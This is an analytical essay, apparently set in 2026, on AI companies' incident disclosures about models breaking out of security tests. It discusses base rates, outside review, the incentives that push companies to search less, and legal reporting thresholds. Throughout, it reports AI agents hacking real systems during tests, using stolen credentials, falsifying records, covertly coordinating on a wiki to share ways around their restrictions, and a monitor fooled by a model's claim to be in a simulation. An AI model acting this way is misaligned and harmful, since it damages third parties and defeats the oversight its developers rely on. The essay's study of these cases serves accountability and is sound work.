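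In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about human extinction, then rose when the press covered AI-related suicides in late August 2025. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. They argue that organised interests largely decide what happens to issues the public gives low priority, and that the technology industry is much better organised than its critics.

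Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and openly recommend using the availability heuristic to do it. That makes them would-be availability entrepreneurs, but it does not make their evidence wrong. Searches measure attention rather than policy, which is a more serious problem. Padilla introduced SB 243 seven months before searches rose, and the state Senate had already passed it once by then. One widely reported lawsuit and a determined legislator were enough to get the bill that far. The surge in public interest coincided with the bill's last round of weakening.

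Two major laws also count against the claim that regulators act only after a vivid incident. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, in September 2025, months before the first known break-in by an AI model during a test. It already covered some kinds of loss of control, although the best-known examples at the time came from tests. In both cases, expert concern and political effort led policymakers to address a danger before the public had seen a dramatic example of it.

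A weaker but more convincing claim is that vivid incidents help most when victims are too scattered or poorly organised to get a hearing, as the parents who testified about chatbots were before their lawsuits became news. The British response to Grok also suggests that an incident can make a government use a law it has left unused. To find harms that never produce a vivid incident, regulators need another way, such as routine audits, random checks of AI decisions, or a complaints system that does not require people to know that an AI system was involved.

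## Do AI companies' incident disclosures make the public picture more accurate?

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies whose models carried them out. An incident disclosure is an AI company's public account of an incident involving its own models. It can contain facts that outsiders cannot get any other way, such as what a model wrote in its reasoning just before it attacked. But the company also chooses when to publish, which cause to name and how much evidence to withhold, and companies made these choices very differently in 2026.

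### Who spoke first

| Incident | Time from discovery to publication | Who spoke first | First stated cause | Denominator | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Two days after the alert | The victim | Models looking for a test's solutions | Agents launched and agents involved | METR and Redwood Research, on about a week of events |
| First three Claude break-ins | Six days | Anthropic | Mainly a misconfiguration | 141,006 test runs | Agreement with METR |
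| Fourth Claude break-in | One to six weeks | Anthropic | Misconfiguration and misaligned behaviour | About 481 million transcripts | Agreement with METR |
| Muse Spark break-in | Unknown | Meta | A contractor's misconfiguration | None reported | None reported |
| Gemini break-ins | About seven weeks, if Google learned of them from Irregular's warning in late July | The *Wall Street Journal* | Misconfiguration | None reported | None reported |
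| Agents on a German wiki | Probably about 75 days | Outside researchers | Agents using the site as a message board | None reported | Researchers using public records |

OpenAI looks quickest to disclose, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. A company can publish promptly after a discovery it should have made much sooner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise the company's incident response, which might help staff get the next odd observation to someone who understands it.

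Anthropic's speed made its first account less accurate. The company later said it had relied on a quick search by AI agents because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon, and that this search missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in. Anthropic first blamed a misconfiguration, but by 31 August it was also naming alignment problems, and on 9 September it withdrew its July judgement.

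In the meantime, Anthropic had given Congress its first explanation. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

Anthropic would have produced a better account if it had waited until September, but other companies would have had six fewer weeks to check their own tests. It said in July that its post reflected its current understanding and might change, but it could have attached that warning specifically to the claim about the cause, which was much less certain than the dates or the number of victims.

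### The wiki incident

DSEwiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it to leave messages for one another during a web research task. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The site's moderators started deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page, Fortune (2026) reported.

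The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, according to Willison's timeline. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that visitors with links to OpenAI had viewed the site just before the agents stopped. They concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The timing makes this inference reasonable, but the visits alone do not prove it.

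OpenAI said nothing publicly. Four researchers rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history, found roughly 17,000 posts, and published their report on Friday 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) noted that the statement followed the agency's own story.

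OpenAI explained that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not look like ordinary security incidents. In the same statement, quoted in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), OpenAI promised a framework within weeks. The explanation has some merit, because the direct harm was a mess on a nearly abandoned website, and a standard based on harm would probably not have required a report.

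The behaviour was much more informative than the harm. OpenAI had not asked the agents to cooperate, but they were sharing ways to get past its restrictions with one another, as they would again in July. A public notice in late June might have led other companies to check their tests a month before Anthropic did. OpenAI's silence also became news and gave readers a reason to wonder what else the company knew.

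Other people then reported the story with varying care. The machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to the spring of 2024, two years too early. Another OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), treats the wiki events and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident. An early account from OpenAI that included dates would have made both mistakes less likely.

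### One in 47,000, or four in five

Anthropic was unusual in publishing how many test runs it searched. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. One incident involved four runs, so the share of runs with a break-in was higher, at about one in 23,500. Neither figure is the chance that a Claude model will attack a third party when it is able to, though both sound reassuring.

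A test run provides little evidence about whether a model will break into a real company unless the model can reach one and has some reason to try. The break-in rate should therefore be calculated only from runs that meet both conditions. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but the July account does not say how many gave a model both an open connection and a target it could not reach as intended. If 20 runs did, six break-ins would be a rate of 30%.

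The wider search in September shows the problem clearly. Anthropic found one more break-in, but the apparent rate fell about 2,500-fold because the search also added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking.

| What the cases are divided by | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's September search | 4 incidents in about 481 million | One in 120 million |
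| Test runs in Anthropic's July search | 3 incidents in 141,006 | One in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with internet access switched on | 10 runs with unauthorised actions in 122 | 8% |
| Attempts in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario | Severely harmful actions | About 80% |

These rows have different denominators, cover different models and count different acts. The top row is useful for estimating how much harm Anthropic's past work did to outsiders, if the search found everything. The bottom row is a better guide to what Mythos 5 would do in the same circumstances, which a test designer needs to know.

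Any rate also depends on what share of incidents the search finds. Anthropic reported that its wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A search that finds only 80% of break-ins would still find all four about 41% of the time, and one that finds half would do so about 6% of the time. The company could measure that share properly by hiding artificial break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

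### What outside reviewers can see

METR's investigation corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is a good argument for letting outsiders investigate. But Fortune reported that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered only about a week. On the day the findings appeared, Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

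The wiki activity ended on 2 July, so it fell outside the period METR examined. The people who exposed it had no access to OpenAI. They succeeded because the agents used a public site that kept its edit history, so the same method would not work for agents that passed messages on a private server.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. These terms make METR less likely to miss a neighbouring incident, though it still depends on Anthropic to hand over complete records.

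A public document can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a case that METR's staff found in October. They were examining Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe, and they had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have corrected for the omission.

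Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Their review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's report, so it doesn't measure how much weaker the monitoring was. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so it allowed an unflattering finding to appear.

Anthropic made heavier use of its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The assessment covered the speed of AI research, not incidents, but the arrangement would suit incident reports well. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so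 readers could tell roughly where the gaps were.

### How openness can mislead

Suppose two companies have each had ten break-ins. One searches all its records and publishes the nine it finds. The other checks a small sample and publishes the one it finds. Both have been honest about what they know, but the more careful company looks nine times as dangerous.

A reader who compares Anthropic's four break-ins with Meta's one may be misled, because the comparison is fair only if Meta searched as hard and ran a similar number of risky tests. If the public punishes companies for each incident they admit to, a company's safest policy is to search less. A rule that covers only known incidents creates the same incentive. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, made a related point to Muncaster about the wiki: "You can't disclose what you can't see."

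Disclosures also prompt one another, so old events become public close together. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) presented Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements together as evidence that models were reaching real systems during safety tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful, advising that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" although the risk was no longer hypothetical. That advice was sound at the time because the first disclosure had led to the second.

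People may remember the most striking parts of a disclosure longer than its explanation. Anthropic published the full transcript, which shows Mythos 5 uploading malicious code, so that other researchers could examine it. That was valuable, but transcripts are also full of quotations that resemble confessions. The model's remark that the upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet is as easy to repeat now as it was in July, although Anthropic has since changed its view of what the surrounding reasoning meant.

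In a 1994 experiment on why corrections fail in this way, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers accepted the correction but went on using the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson. This suggests that an AI company withdrawing an explanation should also give a new one, in the same place as the old one.

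### What the public would otherwise have missed

The clearest argument for disclosure is that the public would have known less without it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July had noticed anything. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the summer's story would have been mainly about OpenAI, and readers might reasonably have concluded that one careless company was to blame.

Anthropic's account pointed to the shared contractor. By September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) described "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". That description may understate the models' role, but it gave other companies a specific problem to fix.

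Some of the most useful disclosures were also embarrassing. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, including one that reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have caught the three main break-ins. The reasoning monitor would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. No outsider could have discovered this, and any company that relies on similar monitoring needs to know it.

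### Does confessing first build trust?

Lawyers have long believed that it is better to reveal damaging facts about a client before the other side does, a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it with mock juries in 1993. In both a criminal and a civil case, damaging information hurt a side less if that side had brought it up first.

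Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found a similar effect for organisations in 2005. Participants read about a crisis that either the organisation or somebody else had revealed. They considered the organisation more credible when it revealed the crisis itself, and those who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. In an earlier experiment by Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper, journalists thought more highly of an organisation that came forward, but they were also more interested in pursuing the story.

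The effect on perceived severity may help public understanding in some ways and harm it in others. If people take a crisis less seriously because the organisation disclosed it first, they are responding to the organisation's candour, which is at best indirect evidence about the danger. Later work by An-Sofie Claeys and colleagues suggests that people also pay less attention to critical coverage of a crisis that the organisation has already disclosed. The trust a company earns by coming forward could therefore make people more likely to believe a mistaken first explanation.

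In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. Critics of AI companies often make a similar accusation, so the public may be harder to win over than the participants in these experiments. Most of those participants also read about a single invented crisis, whereas Anthropic made several disclosures in three months, and people may grow tired of repeated confessions even if they admire the first.

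None of these experiments measured whether disclosure made people's beliefs more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving people different versions of the same announcement, some of which included the cause and a suitable total to compare the incidents with, and then asking factual questions, such as how many separate faults caused nine break-ins or what a model would probably do if the same fault occurred again. A good disclosure would make people's answers more accurate, whether or not it made them like the company.

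### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots.

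The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

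*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and explains why it may be better to have separate systems for learning and accountability. Learning depends on people speaking freely, which is harder when the same system is used to identify and sometimes penalise them, and few systems manage both. For AI, engineers could report near misses confidentially to a neutral body, and a regulator could separately require public reports of serious harm.

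It also helps to collect reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups ranging from flight attendants to air traffic controllers. The moderators of the German wiki saw thousands of strange posts in June but had no obvious place to report them. If they had, other AI companies could have heard about the episode more than two months before the public did.

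Confidential reports are a poor guide to how often problems occur, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. NASA tried to solve this by asking about 24,000 randomly chosen airline pilots how often they had experienced particular problems. In 2007 it refused to release the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. It published an edited version after an outcry, but a National Research Council panel later advised against using the published data to calculate rates.

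Aviation's worst recent failure happened after the relevant data had been collected. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, in the Washington area, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators then reviewed 944,179 commercial flight operations at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases the aircraft had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the records it needed to recognise the danger, including the total number of flights needed to calculate a rate, but had not acted on them. An archive of AI near misses would be similarly useless unless someone had the job of looking for patterns and the authority to stop a test.

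### A number for nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry has a scale designed for telling the public how bad an event is. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. National authorities assign the rating according to the effect on people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of safety barriers.

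Because the scale counts failed barriers, an event can receive a fairly high rating without hurting anyone. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The event was rated Level 3, although no radiation escaped. A similar scale for AI could show readers that a break-in had done little damage but had got past nearly every safeguard.

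The scale worked badly in its hardest test. On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima, the Japanese authorities gave the accident a provisional Level 4. They raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7 on 12 April. The last change reflected their revised estimate of a release that had mostly happened weeks earlier, but to many people it must have sounded like a new disaster. Because the scale had no level above 7, Fukushima also received the same rating as Chernobyl, although early estimates suggested its release was about a tenth as large.

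A scale for AI incidents would face the same difficulties. Anthropic's revised account in September made its July incidents look worse, though nothing further had happened to the victims. Any rating should therefore include the dates of both the event and the assessment. Someone other than the company should assign the rating, since a company rating its own incidents has an obvious reason to choose the lower of two defensible numbers.

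### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, a term limited to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

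The known break-ins caused nothing on that scale, so those parts of the law do not cover them. The clause on models that deceive their developers might apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because some agents falsified records, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the European market, such as some used in hiring or medical care, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. They have up to 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An unreleased model in a hacking test would normally fall outside Article 73. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models,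 and a code of practice explains how to meet it.

Both laws send incident reports to officials, but neither guarantees that the public will hear about an incident. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does with pilots, but a yearly summary will do little to correct a misleading story while people are still talking about it.

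Under a lower reporting threshold, OpenAI might have had to report the wiki incident before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew of the agents' activity by 22 June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 7 July, three days before the agents found the credentials they used in the attack. A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff had noticed warning signs and missed their significance, and an official might have too.

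### Ten incidents, eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and reporting systems in health, finance and other fields, then applied them to ten incidents, some in varied forms. An assessor works through the criteria in order. They include whether AI helped cause the event, whether the event belongs to a class that demands immediate action, whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm was, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness. The outcome is to escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it.

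| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with AI; mass sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a cluster of Russian influence campaigns; poisoning of a model's data by several agents |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a credible warning that nobody passed on |

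The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk, so the share that led to escalation, one half, is not a detection rate. A discarded case may still deserve public attention in the country where it occurred, since the test assessed only whether an international response was needed.

Gomez and colleagues found that most reporting triggers in SB 53 and the AI Act require harm to have occurred, even when the developer cannot see what happened after a model gave dangerous help. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. SB 53's clause on deception was the only trigger they found that did not require confirmed harm.

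The laws also assess each incident separately. At its peak, X's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the subjects' consent. Millions of such images are plainly a severe harm, even if a single one might rate as moderate. European financial firms already have to treat technical failures that share a root cause as one incident. Under such a rule, the break-ins on Irregular's machines would have produced a single report of one serious fault, which describes what happened more accurately than nine separate reports.

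The wording of a reporting threshold can make it hard to apply or too narrow. "Serious harm to a person's health" is hard for a developer to detect from its own data, while California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but exclude a great deal of lesser harm. Gomez and colleagues also had difficulty classifying severity. They report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm led to escalation because of their severity, although neither reached the required level in any one category on the detailed scale, so both classifications depended partly on judgement.

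Some harms don't appear as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their condition, and with so many users, some will always be in distress. A rule that required a report for every such case would trigger constantly. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies agree on definitions, track the normal rate and report abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud. With 700 million users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean another 210,000 people showing possible signs, even if no single conversation was newsworthy.

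### A worked disclosure

A short public notice could avoid many of these problems if it covered severity, cause, the denominator and the relation to earlier incidents. Most of the facts needed for one about Mythos 5 were available by September. The following is an invented example:

Between April and July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry during a security test. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but an ordinary developer who installed it could also have lost credentials. The model used stolen credentials to enter one company's live database. It is well established that the test machine was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular. That does not explain why the model continued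 despite signs that the internet was real. Experiments suggest, with less certainty, that it interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, but one in 141,006 is not the chance of such behaviour, because the number of runs in which a model had both an open connection and a reason to leave the test is not yet known. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The same fault in Irregular's tests lay behind Anthropic's three other break-ins and incidents at Google, Meta and OpenAI, so they are one failure of test security, though they involve several models. Anthropic found this incident by checking old tests after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so its discovery does not mean that break-ins became more common after that date.

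A journalist would probably still lead with the malicious package. But the contractor's mistake, the uncertainty about the model and the missing number would be in the same few paragraphs, where a reporter on a deadline could find them. Readers can also tell from the notice which number to ask for next, and Anthropic could probably supply it from its own logs.

Corrections should go in the notice itself. If METR's investigation changed the explanation of the model's behaviour, Anthropic would replace the sentence under "Cause", date the change and keep the old wording visible beneath it. People who returned to check a quotation from the transcript would then see the current explanation first.
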